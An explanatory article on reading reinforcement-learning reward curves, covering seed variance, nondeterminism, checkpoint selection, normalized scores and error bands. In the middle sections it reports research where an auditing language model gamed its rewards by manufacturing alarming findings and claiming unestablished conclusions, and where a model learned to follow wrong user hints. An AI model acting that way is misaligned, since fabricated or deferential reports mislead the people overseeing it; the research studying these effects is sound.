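*Feasibility-Aware Energy Management of a Hydrogen-Enabled Community Microgrid* (Atef, Alahakoon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the apparent result can depend on when training stops. The researchers trained a PPO agent to manage electricity for a simulated community of 1,000 households in Rockhampton, Australia. The agent controlled a battery, hydrogen storage and a diesel generator, and the reward penalized operating costs and unmet demand. They trained it with one seed for 300 episodes, each covering a year in hourly steps.

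| Episode | Return | What the training record up to that point might suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | −8,938 | The agent has found its best policy so far |
| 97 | −1,246,934 | Something has gone badly wrong |
| 115 | −1,400,100 | Training has failed |
| 300 | −22,079 | The agent has recovered and settled |

The return reached its highest value of the run at episode 95, but it had not plateaued. Its standard deviation over the first 96 episodes was about 295,000. A reader looking at the return at episode 95 might reasonably have called the training a success, but two episodes later the loss was about 140 times larger.

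The return recovered slowly at first and then quickly after episode 210. It averaged −22,157 over the final window, a loss about two and a half times as large as at episode 95. Because the return was varying much less by then, a reader who saw only the end of the curve might conclude that the agent had converged. Episode 95 was the best of 300, which was partly luck, since the starting storage levels and the power cuts were random. Even so, the comparison gives no reason to think the agent had returned to its best policy.

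Atef and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3,848 for episodes 211 to 300, but they also report that the return rose from about −650,000 to −22,000 over the same episodes. Any 90 returns that include both values must have a standard deviation of at least 46,000, so the reported figure probably covers a shorter stretch near the end.

The training record also doesn't match the separate annual evaluation. Under the stated reward formula, the evaluation's costs and unmet demand imply a return of about +149,000, but no training episode returned more than −8,938. Exploration may have lowered the training returns, but the two records may also come from different policies or settings. Atef and colleagues say they do not know which checkpoint produced the annual results.

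They conclude only that "one run recovered from a severe collapse", which does not show that training was reproducibly stable or had converged. They suggest that an excessive policy update, errors in the value network, or the rule that converts impossible commands into feasible ones may have caused the collapse, but they cannot tell which from their records. The recovery makes it unlikely that the network had collapsed as completely as those in Moalla and colleagues' experiments. They recommend that future work use at least five seeds and choose checkpoints by performance on separate data.

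### Equal returns can hide different behaviour

Even a steady return doesn't show what the agent has learned to do. Suppose the goal in the small maze is always in the top-right corner. One policy heads for the goal and another heads for that corner. Both take 15 steps and earn 0.86, so we can't tell them apart from any training curve. If the goal moves to the bottom-left corner, the first policy still finds it, while the second goes to the top-right corner and earns nothing.

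Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. To detect it, a test has to separate the two goals, as moving the goal does in the maze, so more episodes of the original task would not help. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, study the problem with over 100 training sequences and more than 250 test environments unlike those used in training.

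A language-model experiment shows how strongly an unrewarded behaviour can develop. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a supposed user, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90% of the time, and then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints.

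When the training hints were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of the three runs learned to follow almost every wrong hint. When hints were right half the time, one of three did. The effect was near zero when hints were right 25% of the time or less, or when there were no hints. A model that always copied hints that were right 90% of the time would fail every question with a wrong hint, but it would still earn 90% of the maximum reward in training, so its curve could look only slightly worse than that of a model that had learned arithmetic.

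Soubki and colleagues explain such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread through a population. Let s be 1 if an answer follows the hint and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the average of s is then

change in trait = covariance(ω, s).

For example, suppose half of a model's answers follow the hint. If an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9, the share following the hint rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and the covariance is 0.05.

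The same equation holds for the reward r if each answer always earns the same reward. The average reward stays flat when covariance(ω, r) is zero, but covariance(ω, s) can still be positive or negative. This happens, for example, if an update shifts probability from short correct answers to long ones. Soubki and colleagues did not test for changes during a reward plateau, so we can't tell from their experiments how common this is. They observed the reverse in a second experiment, where several internal features of a model levelled off after three to five updates while its accuracy kept improving.

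### The reward can rise while quality falls

Many tasks have no exact measure of success, so researchers use a score from a trained model instead. This score only estimates quality, so training also favours outputs that the scoring model overrates. Reward can then rise because the agent is getting better at exploiting those errors.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first rewarded it with a score for how concerning its findings were, then with a yes-or-no reward on target models in which they had planted a behaviour. The auditor learned to game both rewards, by manufacturing alarming findings or by describing conclusions it had not established. A rising curve for either reward would have looked like progress in auditing.

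Rosu and Wang got a more robust reward from a judge that compared two investigations of the same target. They also had to include harmless targets in training to keep false alarms low. In their best setup, audit quality reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for a stronger model without this training, and the score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. The improvement is credible because they tracked these results separately from the training reward.

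A learning curve can also stay flat because the reward is based on comparisons. If the same auditor produces both investigations and one must win, the average win rate is always one half, however much the auditor improves.

### In self-play, the average reward cannot show progress

Agents for competitive games often learn by playing against copies of themselves. In a symmetric zero-sum game, both players have the same options and their rewards always add up to zero. The average reward of the two copies is therefore zero however well they play, so a flat curve of that average contains no information about their skill.

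A better measure is exploitability, which in such a game is the average reward that the best possible opponent would earn against the policy. In rock-paper-scissors, let r, p and s be the probabilities that the agent plays rock, paper and scissors. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, an opponent earns s − p by always playing rock, r − s by always playing paper, and p − r by always playing scissors. Exploitability is the largest of these three numbers.

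| Rock, paper, scissors | Average reward against a copy | Best reply | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | Paper | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | Paper | 0.25 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | Paper | 0.1 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | Any | 0 |

An agent can also beat its previous checkpoint without making progress. If it switches from always playing rock to always playing paper, and then to always playing scissors, it beats its previous version each time, but its exploitability stays at 1. A player who picked one of these three checkpoints at random before each game would have an exploitability of zero, so a set of checkpoints can be much stronger than any one of them.

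In large games, finding the best possible opponent is usually impractical, so researchers can instead freeze the agent and train a new opponent to beat it. If the new opponent wins 70% of its games, the best possible opponent would win at least that often. If it wins only half, the agent may be hard to exploit, or the opponent's training may have plateaued.

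## Why do identical training runs end at different reward levels?

Runs with the same code, settings, environment and amount of training can still end at very different reward levels. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) reports that PPO runs differing only in their seeds ended with between about 200 and about 900 points out of 1,000 on a task in which a simulated two-legged robot has to stand up. The seed matters this much because the agent produces its own training data, so luck early in a run changes what the agent does and therefore what it later learns from.

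### Where the randomness comes from

A typical run has five sources of randomness:

- The network starts from random initial weights.
- The agent takes random actions to explore.
- Many algorithms learn from random batches of stored experience, so the order of the data varies.
- The environment may have random starting positions or random outcomes.
- The graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic, may round its results slightly differently each time.

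In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) wrote a version of DQN that controlled all five of these sources, then let one vary at a time to measure its effect. Each group of five agents trained for 20 million steps on the Atari game Breakout, then played 100 test episodes without exploring.

| What varied between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
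|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Order of the data | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| GPU rounding | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Environment | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |

Any one of the five sources of randomness was enough to make the runs differ. Their ranking is much less certain, because five runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. When Nagarajan and colleagues scored each run by its best checkpoint instead of its last, the figure for data order rose from 7% to 21%, mainly because of one unusually good run. The runs in the environment group also used a harder version of the game, which repeated the agent's previous action instead of its chosen one a quarter of the time.

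### How early luck changes later data

In all the groups that varied, the agents' scores were close together early in training and moved apart later. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a "cascading effect". A slight difference in the weights eventually changes which action has the highest Q-value, so the agent takes a different action, reaches different situations and stores different experience. Its next updates therefore differ more, and so does its behaviour. In the GPU group, the rounding differences were so small that the agents behaved alike for tens of thousands of steps before one chose a different action.

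Identical training runs can also end at different reward levels in the small maze. Suppose one agent first reaches the goal by a 40-step detour, for a return of 0.67, and another happens to find the 15-step route, for a return of 0.86. Each becomes more likely to repeat the route it found. The first agent then collects most of its new data on the detour, and it will find the shorter route only if it makes several exploratory moves in the right order.

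A tiny difference in the starting policy can sometimes determine which policy an agent learns. In Bhandari and Russo's two-state task, agents that start just below and just above a one-third chance of choosing right end up with opposite policies.

In supervised learning, a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, so this feedback is missing. A photograph of a cat stays in the dataset however badly the network classifies it. Small differences between runs still grow. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent made performance vary between runs about as much as any other source of randomness did.

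But supervised runs usually end up about equally good. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) shows that over 500 seeds, accuracies near 90.5% were as common as accuracies near 91.0%. With a different network, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a mean of 94.42% and some seeds above 95%. These high-scoring seeds mostly had not produced better networks. Seeds that did well on one set of test data did hardly any better than other seeds on a second, with a correlation of only 3.1%, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026).

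The same paper reports an exception in certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that no small change to the input will alter the network's answer. Across ten seeds, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points, and the best and worst seeds were 83 points apart. For ordinary accuracy on the large ImageNet dataset, the standard deviation over 50 seeds was 0.1 points, and the best and worst seeds were 0.5 points apart. Supervised learning is therefore stable in the quantity it trains for but may not be in others.

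Tanaka and Mahmood compared how much results vary between runs in supervised and reinforcement learning. They trained image classifiers and an object detector 100 times each and measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a percentage of the possible range. The gap was never more than 5%. For PPO, it averaged 29% on control tasks that PPO could at least partly learn.

### Ten runs that gave two different curves

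Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) first reported the best-known demonstration of the problem in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, and Henderson and colleagues then made it widely known. The researchers trained an agent ten times with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, on a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average curves were visibly apart, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

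A t-test compares the difference between two averages with the variation inside the groups. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups come from the same distribution. Here they did, because every run used the same algorithm and settings, so the "significant" difference was a false positive. Henderson and colleagues correctly concluded that an average over a few runs can mislead. But their claim that seeds alone can create "statistically different distributions" goes too far, because the two groups were different samples from a single distribution.

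The experiment also can't show how often this happens. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways. If returns follow a bell curve, an average of about 6 of those splits will reach p < 0.05 by chance. Some splits are bound to look striking. If the ten returns are evenly spaced, for example, comparing the top five with the bottom five gives t = 5 and p ≈ 0.001, even if the best and worst runs are only a point apart.

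Islam and colleagues say they formed the groups at random, which makes the result more informative than a hand-picked split would be. But it is only one split, and they averaged the t-test over the whole course of training, so the p-value doesn't have its ordinary meaning. When they repeated the comparison with a one-legged robot called Hopper, the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). The HalfCheetah result shows that five runs can give a badly misleading average, but finding out how often this happens requires many more than ten runs.

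### What 100 runs look like

Tanaka and Mahmood provide the best measurements so far. They trained two algorithms 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. They ran PPO for 10 million steps per run and soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns a policy and Q-values together and uses an entropy bonus, for 1 million. They scored each run by its average return over all its training episodes, so a run scores badly if it learns slowly or ends at a low level.

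Some of the score distributions were roughly bell-shaped, some had a single peak with a long tail on one side, and others had two separate peaks. Tanaka and Mahmood applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether data are compatible with a normal distribution, or bell curve. Only about 32% of the 118 distributions passed, whereas about 95% would have passed if all of them had been normal. Passing is also weak evidence of normality, since the test can miss departures from it.

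The two-peaked distributions matter most for reading a learning curve. In pendulum-swingup, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there, about 30% of the PPO runs failed and scored near zero, while the others learned the task. The failure rate can be used to calculate what the 2017 experiment couldn't show: if each run has a 30% chance of failing, about 17% of five-run experiments will contain no failures, and in about 16% most runs will fail. Two careful teams could therefore run the same code five times each and reach opposite conclusions about whether PPO can solve the task.

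Tanaka and Mahmood then compared PPO and SAC with TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. In the table, every figure is a percentage of the maximum score. The spread is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs.

| Algorithm | Steps per run | Median run, 48 tasks | Spread over the whole run, 21 tasks | Spread over the last 100,000 steps, 21 tasks |
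|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 28.9 | 29.3 | 33.4 |
| SAC | 1 million | 26.4 | 19.9 | 25.3 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 39.8 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 40.7 | 18.2 | 17.5 |

TD-MPC had the narrowest spread and learned from far less experience than PPO. For PPO and SAC, the spread at the end of training was wider than the spread over the whole run, so the weaker runs were not catching up.

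The spread figures leave out 27 tasks on which at least one algorithm scored below 200 out of 1,000 points even in its 95th percentile run. An algorithm that fails every time has almost no spread, so including those tasks would have made failing algorithms look consistent. TD-MPC's runs end at similar rewards, but on 17 of the 48 tasks even its 95th percentile run scored below 200.

An algorithm can improve the typical run without narrowing the spread between runs by much. Tanaka and Mahmood compared DQN with Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, on five Atari games. The median run rose from 23% of the range with DQN to 57% with Rainbow, but the average spread fell only from 17% to 14%.

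### Why some runs never start learning

In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) looked for the cause of the failed runs. They used DrQ-v2, an agent that controls simulated robots from camera images. Its actor network chooses actions, and its critic network estimates their Q-values. They trained the agent with 40 seeds on each of five tasks where it was known to be erratic. On the walking task, a few runs accounted for most of the spread in reward. These runs did not improve in the first 500 episodes, and most did not improve in the next 500 either.

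In an experiment by Bjorck and colleagues, the initial weights clearly did not decide the outcome of training. They trained pairs of agents that shared their initial weights and first experience but differed in all later randomness. If some starts were good and others bad, the two agents in a pair should have had similar results, but the correlation was close to zero. With only ten pairs per task, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

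This finding is compatible with that of Nagarajan and colleagues, although their agents varied most when only the initial weights differed. Changing the initial weights is enough to make a run develop differently, but its final reward also depends on all the randomness later in training, so the same initial weights can do well in one run and badly in the next. The two teams also used different algorithms and tasks, which may account for some of the difference between their results.

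Bjorck and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. When they replaced a growing share of a good agent's actions with random ones, its return declined gradually, so the tasks were not so delicate that any early mistake was fatal. Starting from image-processing layers that had already trained successfully left the average spread about as large as before, so the failures were not explained by agents never learning to interpret the camera images.

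The failed runs did share a symptom: their actions stayed at the extremes. The actor's raw output passes through the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The slope of tanh is 0.42 at an input of 1 but only 0.0002 at an input of 5. The actor's gradient is multiplied by this slope, so the actor almost stops learning once its raw outputs are large. All the runs seemed to start in this state. Most escaped it, at different times, but the failed runs never did.

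The most effective single remedy was to rescale the signals entering the final layer so that their overall size was always 1. Applying this "penultimate normalization" to both networks reduced the standard deviation on the walking task from 350 to 7 and raised the mean return from 769 to 962. By combining several remedies, Bjorck and colleagues cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks to less than a third, which shows that much of the spread had come from a repairable defect in the agent.

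Normalization does not narrow the spread between runs for every algorithm. Tanaka and Mahmood added penultimate normalization and layer normalization to PPO and SAC. Each method narrowed PPO's spread, and combining them narrowed it most. SAC's spread mostly stayed the same or grew, though they kept the default settings, so SAC might respond better after retuning.

### One trained agent also varies from episode to episode

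A single trained agent with frozen weights can also earn very different returns from one episode to the next. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on five Atari games, then had each agent play 100 games.

In Breakout, the PPO agents' scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level. In Q\*bert, individual agents trained with the A2C algorithm typically scored either low or high. Their mean of about 2,425 fell between these two peaks and was one of the least common results. Space Invaders scores also had two peaks, but only when Clary and colleagues pooled the ten agents, so the difference there was between runs. A histogram of all the scores looks similar whether the variation is within agents or between them, so distinguishing the two requires a separate histogram for each agent.

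Bjorck and colleagues worked out how the two kinds of variation combine. If a researcher trains R agents and tests each on E episodes, the variance of the overall average is

B/R + W/(R × E)

where B is the variance between runs and W is the variance between episodes of the same agent. More episodes shrink only the second term, while more runs shrink both. The table gives the square roots of B and W, which are standard deviations in points, calculated from their estimates for ten agents with ten episodes each.

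| Task | Between runs (√B) | Between episodes of one agent (√W) |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 283 | 44 |
| Hopper | 99 | 21 |
| Acrobot | 76 | 106 |
| Finger turn | 235 | 379 |
| Reacher | 188 | 420 |

A few episodes are enough to tell whether an agent has learned the walking task, but on the reaching task, a single episode is weak evidence of how well an agent has learned. Even there, extra episodes are of limited help. With ten agents tested on ten episodes each, the standard error of the average (its uncertainty) is about 73 points. Testing each agent on 100 episodes would reduce it to 61, while training 20 agents and testing each on ten would reduce it to 51. Test episodes take much less computation than training runs, though, so it still makes sense to use plenty of them.

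### Why the same seed may not give the same run

On a GPU, runs with the same random seed often differ, and they can end with almost unrelated scores. The seed fixes the output of the random number generators, but the GPU splits a long sum among many processors and may add the parts in a different order each time. The order matters because computers round after every addition. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes out as 0, because rounding removes the 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes out as 1. The differences in a real network are usually far smaller, but the feedback through the agent's data amplifies them.

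Many programs offer a setting that forces the GPU to add in a fixed order. Nagarajan and colleagues used this setting, controlled every other source of randomness, and obtained five identical learning curves. But the same program produced a different curve on a second machine with a different GPU, operating system and software libraries.

Simulators can also add randomness. Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator, usually exchanges messages with the agent through separate software. The message delay varies, so an action may take effect a few simulation steps earlier or later than in the previous run. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) removes this delay by strictly alternating between the agent's commands and the physics in one process. The paper then uses PPO to train a simulated drone to hover.

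Haridevan and colleagues trained five runs with the same seed, and all ended with a return of 18.43 and had identical networks at every checkpoint. With different seeds, five runs averaged a return of 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27. This spread doesn't include variation from the environment's own seed, which was fixed in both groups.

Repeating a run exactly helps researchers find bugs and check a published result, but it gives no information about other seeds. The standard deviation of zero in the first group means the computer repeated one calculation five times, so those five runs count as one when estimating how well PPO learns to hover. If PPO failed on 30% of seeds, a researcher who happened to choose a successful seed could repeat the run indefinitely without seeing a failure.

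## How should reward levels from different runs be read?

Runs with identical settings can end with very different rewards, so a published reward level usually summarizes several runs. That level depends not only on how well the agents performed, but also on how the researchers measured each run, which runs they kept and how they combined them.

### What has to match

Reward levels from two runs can be compared directly only if they measure the same reward. Researchers often multiply an environment's rewards by a constant, such as 0.1, because very large rewards can make a network hard to train. Henderson and colleagues found that the choice of constant can strongly affect what the agent learns. The constant also changes the scale of the curve if researchers plot the rescaled rewards. With a constant of 0.1, a return of 3,000 appears as 300. Levels also differ in meaning if one paper discounts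 the return and another doesn't. When the discount is part of the learning algorithm rather than the task, Patterson and colleagues advise reporting the undiscounted return.

Episode length can matter just as much. In Mountain Car, the agent loses one point per step until it gets a car up a hill, and in early versions of the task its first episode could take thousands of steps. A later version cuts episodes off at 200 steps, so no return can be lower than −200. Patterson and colleagues trained the same algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. Shorter limits gave better average returns and less variation between runs. They measured an average return of about −425 for DQN on this task, which would be impossible under a 200-step limit.

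Two programs that implement the same algorithm may also perform differently. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network and settings and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. The implementation that scored lowest on HalfCheetah scored highest on Hopper, with 2,828. Each figure averages only five runs, but gaps this large make it risky to compare a new method with a competing method's score from different code.

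Reward levels also depend on test conditions. Exploration lowers training return and may lower evaluation return too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out that the code for DrQ, an agent for Atari games, took random actions 5% of the time during testing, instead of the usual 0.1%. Over 1,000 actions, that is about 50 random actions instead of one. They therefore also ran DrQ with the standard settings and listed the two versions separately.

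Runs should also be compared after the same amount of training, measured in the same unit. In Atari experiments, one step usually covers four frames, so 200 million frames are 50 million steps.

Even when all of this matches, readers still need to know what behaviour a reward level corresponds to. In Swimmer, a simulated robot is supposed to swim forward, but Henderson and colleagues found that it can earn about 130 by curling up and flailing, which is more than the average of 107 they measured for PPO.

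### What normalized scores hide

To combine tasks with different scales, researchers convert each return to a normalized score:

(return − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)

For Atari games, the low reference is usually a random agent's score and the high reference is an average human's score. A normalized score of 0 then means random play and 1 means human level.

The choice of references can decide which method looks better. Papers on Procgen, a set of 16 games, often divide a method's score by PPO's. Suppose a new method plays three games in which scores run from 0 to 10:

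| Game | PPO | New method | New method divided by PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 4.00 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |
| Mean | 5.5 | 5.3 | 1.92 |

The new method's average score is slightly lower than PPO's, but the last column makes it look almost twice as good. Game A dominates that result because PPO's score there is so small. Agarwal and colleagues found that PPO-normalized means on Procgen depend heavily on a few games, and they recommend normalizing by the estimated minimum and maximum scores instead.

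Human-normalized means have the same weakness. DreamerV2 and M-IQN both have normalized scores above 50 on the game James Bond. In an average over 55 games, that one game adds more than 0.9, nearly as much as improving from random play to human level in every game. The median avoids this problem, but an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. Agarwal and colleagues also observe that recent algorithms improve on average but seem to do worse on games where they are still below human level. This pattern would be visible in a table of scores for each game but not in a single average.

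### Which checkpoints count

One run can have several scores, depending on which part of training the researchers use.

| Score | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole run | Reward earned while learning | Mixes speed of learning with final level |
| Last checkpoint | The policy that exists when training stops | May fall on an unusually good or bad moment |
| Average of late checkpoints | The typical level near the end | Too low for an agent that is still improving |
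| Best checkpoint | The best policy the run produced | Favours checkpoints that were lucky in testing |

The ranking of two algorithms can reverse depending on whether reward is averaged over the whole run or only its last steps. In the 100-run experiments by Tanaka and Mahmood, PPO's median run averaged a higher score than SAC's over all of training. Over the last 100,000 steps, SAC was ahead, with 32.1% of the maximum score to PPO's 30.5%. The whole-run average is the right choice for an agent that has to earn reward while it learns, and the late average is better for one that will be used after training.

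Researchers sometimes leave this choice to their software. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) examines how common libraries handle it. Stable-Baselines3 returns the last policy by default, but it can also test policies periodically and keep the best. Sample Factory and RL Games keep the policy with the best average reward over recent training episodes. Some of those episodes may come from earlier policies, so the average may not reflect the chosen policy alone.

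Echevarrieta and colleagues tested common rules for choosing a policy from a training run. They trained PPO with 30 seeds on each of seven control tasks and estimated every policy's true return from 500 fixed starting positions. They found that the rules can select a policy considerably worse than the best one in the run. They recommend using separate validation episodes to choose the policy, but limiting the time spent on them because it could otherwise go into more training.

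The last checkpoint is particularly unreliable when an agent's performance fluctuates. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) compares its own algorithm, TCIRL, with DQN on two small simulated tasks. In both, the environment changes permanently once the agent completes a hidden sequence of events: a patient can recover after the agent visits gene sites in the right order, or congestion forms after a certain pattern of traffic-light changes.

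Each agent was trained with 50 seeds and tested at 501 checkpoints. Over the last 20 checkpoints, the standard deviation of a typical seed's return was between 5.1 and 21.0 points for DQN, depending on the task and the version of DQN, and at most 0.6 for TCIRL. In 39 of the 50 runs of the better DQN version on the gene task, the share of test episodes in which the agent triggered recovery fell at least once from 90% or more to 20% or less. The result at the last checkpoint of such a run is weak evidence of how the agent performed at the checkpoints just before it.

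Corazza and colleagues therefore scored each run by a moving average over its late checkpoints. TCIRL scored 83.6 in the gene task and 64.2 in the traffic task, and the better DQN version scored 38.1 and 46.1. TCIRL still scored higher when they used only the last checkpoint, but DQN's results then varied more between seeds. TCIRL also stores its Q-values in a table and shrinks its learning rates over time, while DQN used a neural network and a constant learning rate, so TCIRL's steadiness may not come mainly from its ability to infer the hidden sequence.

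Averaging late checkpoints can also lower a score. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026), which presents an algorithm for learning from recorded data, reports an average score of 75.0 at the last checkpoint but 73.1 over the last three. The algorithm leads a rival called FAC by more than 12 points, so this difference doesn't change which one scores higher. An exact comparison isn't possible because FAC's developers did not clearly specify which checkpoints their score uses.

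### The best checkpoint is partly lucky

Suppose a robot's true success rate stays at 50% and researchers test it at 20 checkpoints, with 100 episodes each. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the 20 results will be about 9 points above the true rate on average, so the robot will seem to have reached 59%.

*BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for simulated humanoid robots, used about as many checkpoints and the same number of episodes. Scoring each run by its best checkpoint instead of its last five raised the average result by 5.5 points for one method and 13.6 for another. Some of that difference may be real, if performance declined late in training, but chance could account for much of it. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new episodes would remove the luck from its score.

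Clary and colleagues warn that choosing the best checkpoint also favours unstable agents. If results at 20 checkpoints varied independently with a standard deviation of 21 points, the best would be about 39 points above the average. With a standard deviation of 0.6, it would be only about 1 point above. Neighbouring checkpoints usually have similar results, so the real gap is smaller.

Agarwal and colleagues found that differences in scoring rules had distorted published comparisons on Atari 100k, where agents learn each of 26 games in only 100,000 steps. CURL's developers had reported their agent's best result from ten evaluations during training and compared it with end-of-training scores for an older agent, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, its results were far above those reported for CURL. Their experiments strongly suggest that DER was the better agent.

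For another agent, SUNRISE, the developers tried eight configurations and chose the best one separately for each game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this with DER, using eight configurations that differed only in a dummy setting with no effect. Choosing the best of these for each game reproduced a large part of SUNRISE's apparent improvement over DER.

Small differences between runs are the most likely to reverse when a different checkpoint is used. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, compares the best checkpoint on each benchmark with the checkpoint after a fixed amount of training. Using the best checkpoint added 1.98 points for existing methods and 1.71 for the new ones. The main results held, but several differences of less than a point reversed.

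### Keeping only the best runs

Henderson and colleagues noted that some papers reported only the best few of their runs. If ten runs come from a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the best five will score about 654, 600, 566, 538 and 512 on average. Their mean is 574, so reporting only those five raises the mean by 0.74 standard deviations.

Selection also makes the algorithm look more consistent. The five scores above have a standard deviation of only 55, which gives a standard error of 25. The reported mean is three standard errors above the true mean, but a reader who saw only those five runs would have no reason to suspect a problem. Reporting only the best run would raise the reported mean by 1.54 standard deviations, and dropping only the worst would raise it by 0.17.

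Agarwal and colleagues argue that ten runs provide only one result for the method "train ten agents and keep the best". They are replying to the defence that reporting the best run is reasonable because a company could train ten agents and use the best one. Measuring that method properly would take several groups of ten runs, and a fair comparison would give the competing method ten attempts as well.

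### Averages that match no run

Averaging all the runs avoids selection but can still mislead. If ten runs jump from 0 to 100 at ten evenly spaced times, their mean climbs steadily, as with the maze agents that each discovered the route at a different moment. A mean of 50 then indicates that half the runs have learned the task, not that each agent is half as good as it could be. The slope reflects how much the time of discovery varies between runs, so it doesn't show how quickly an agent improves once it starts.

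A single summary number can mislead even after every curve has levelled off. If seven runs end at a reward of 800 and three at 0, the mean is 560, though no run ended near that level. The median is 800, which doesn't reflect the three runs that failed. Reporting that seven runs ended at 800 and three at 0 takes only a few more words and gives every run's final reward.

In Corazza and colleagues' gene task, an agent that could not keep track of the hidden sequence had a mean return of 32.0, but its returns across 50 seeds included a dense cluster of low values and a broad range of higher ones. By the end of training, the agent triggered recovery in most test episodes for half the seeds.

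The mean across runs can also make learning look smoother than it is. Patterson and colleagues ranked 50 DQN runs by their average return and plotted the median run. Its return varied much more from step to step than the mean curve did.

### What the shaded band means

The shaded band around the mean on most learning curves may show how much the runs differ or how uncertain their mean is. Suppose five runs have a standard deviation of 100. The standard error of their mean is 100/√5, or about 45. A 95% confidence interval based on the t distribution extends 2.78 standard errors, or about 124, either side of the mean. The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

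| Band | Either way, 5 runs | Either way, 50 runs | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 100 | 100 | How much runs differ |
| Standard error | 45 | 14 | Uncertainty of the mean |
| 95% t interval | 124 | 28 | Uncertainty of the mean |

If the mean is 500, the same five runs could therefore appear with a band of 400 to 600, 455 to 545, or 376 to 624. Readers can't interpret the band unless the caption identifies it. The last two bands shrink with more runs, but this doesn't mean the agent has become more reliable.

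Patterson and colleagues advise against plotting standard errors, because they amount to confidence intervals with low confidence. With five normally distributed results, the mean plus or minus one standard error contains the true mean only about 63% of the time.

### Which band should researchers plot?

Patterson and colleagues recommend a confidence interval for readers who care about the mean, and a tolerance interval for those who care about how individual agents behave. A tolerance interval is a range built to contain a stated share of all possible runs, such as 90%, with a stated confidence, such as 95%. It starts from the percentiles of the observed runs and is widened because those runs are only a sample.

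Tanaka and Mahmood agree that confidence intervals don't measure the spread between runs, and they argue that the standard deviation often measures it badly. In the example with seven successes and three failures, the standard deviation is 386, so a band of one standard deviation either side of the mean runs from 174 to 946. It excludes all three failed runs and extends well above the successful ones. They found the same problem in their PPO experiment on pendulum-swingup, where the band excluded the 30% of runs that failed.

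They consider tolerance intervals rigorous but needlessly complicated for describing spread, and prefer the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. With many runs, the choice makes little difference. The percentile range leaves out about ten of 100 runs, and a tolerance interval that makes no assumption about the distribution leaves out about three.

Tolerance intervals are more conservative, which matters more when there are few runs. Even the range from the worst to the best of five runs has only about an 8% chance of containing 90% of possible runs. Raising that chance to 95% takes 46 runs. A percentile range from five runs is easy to calculate, but it could lead readers to badly underestimate how much future runs will vary. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that their method is less accurate with few runs, but they still consider it more faithful to the observed results than a standard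 deviation.

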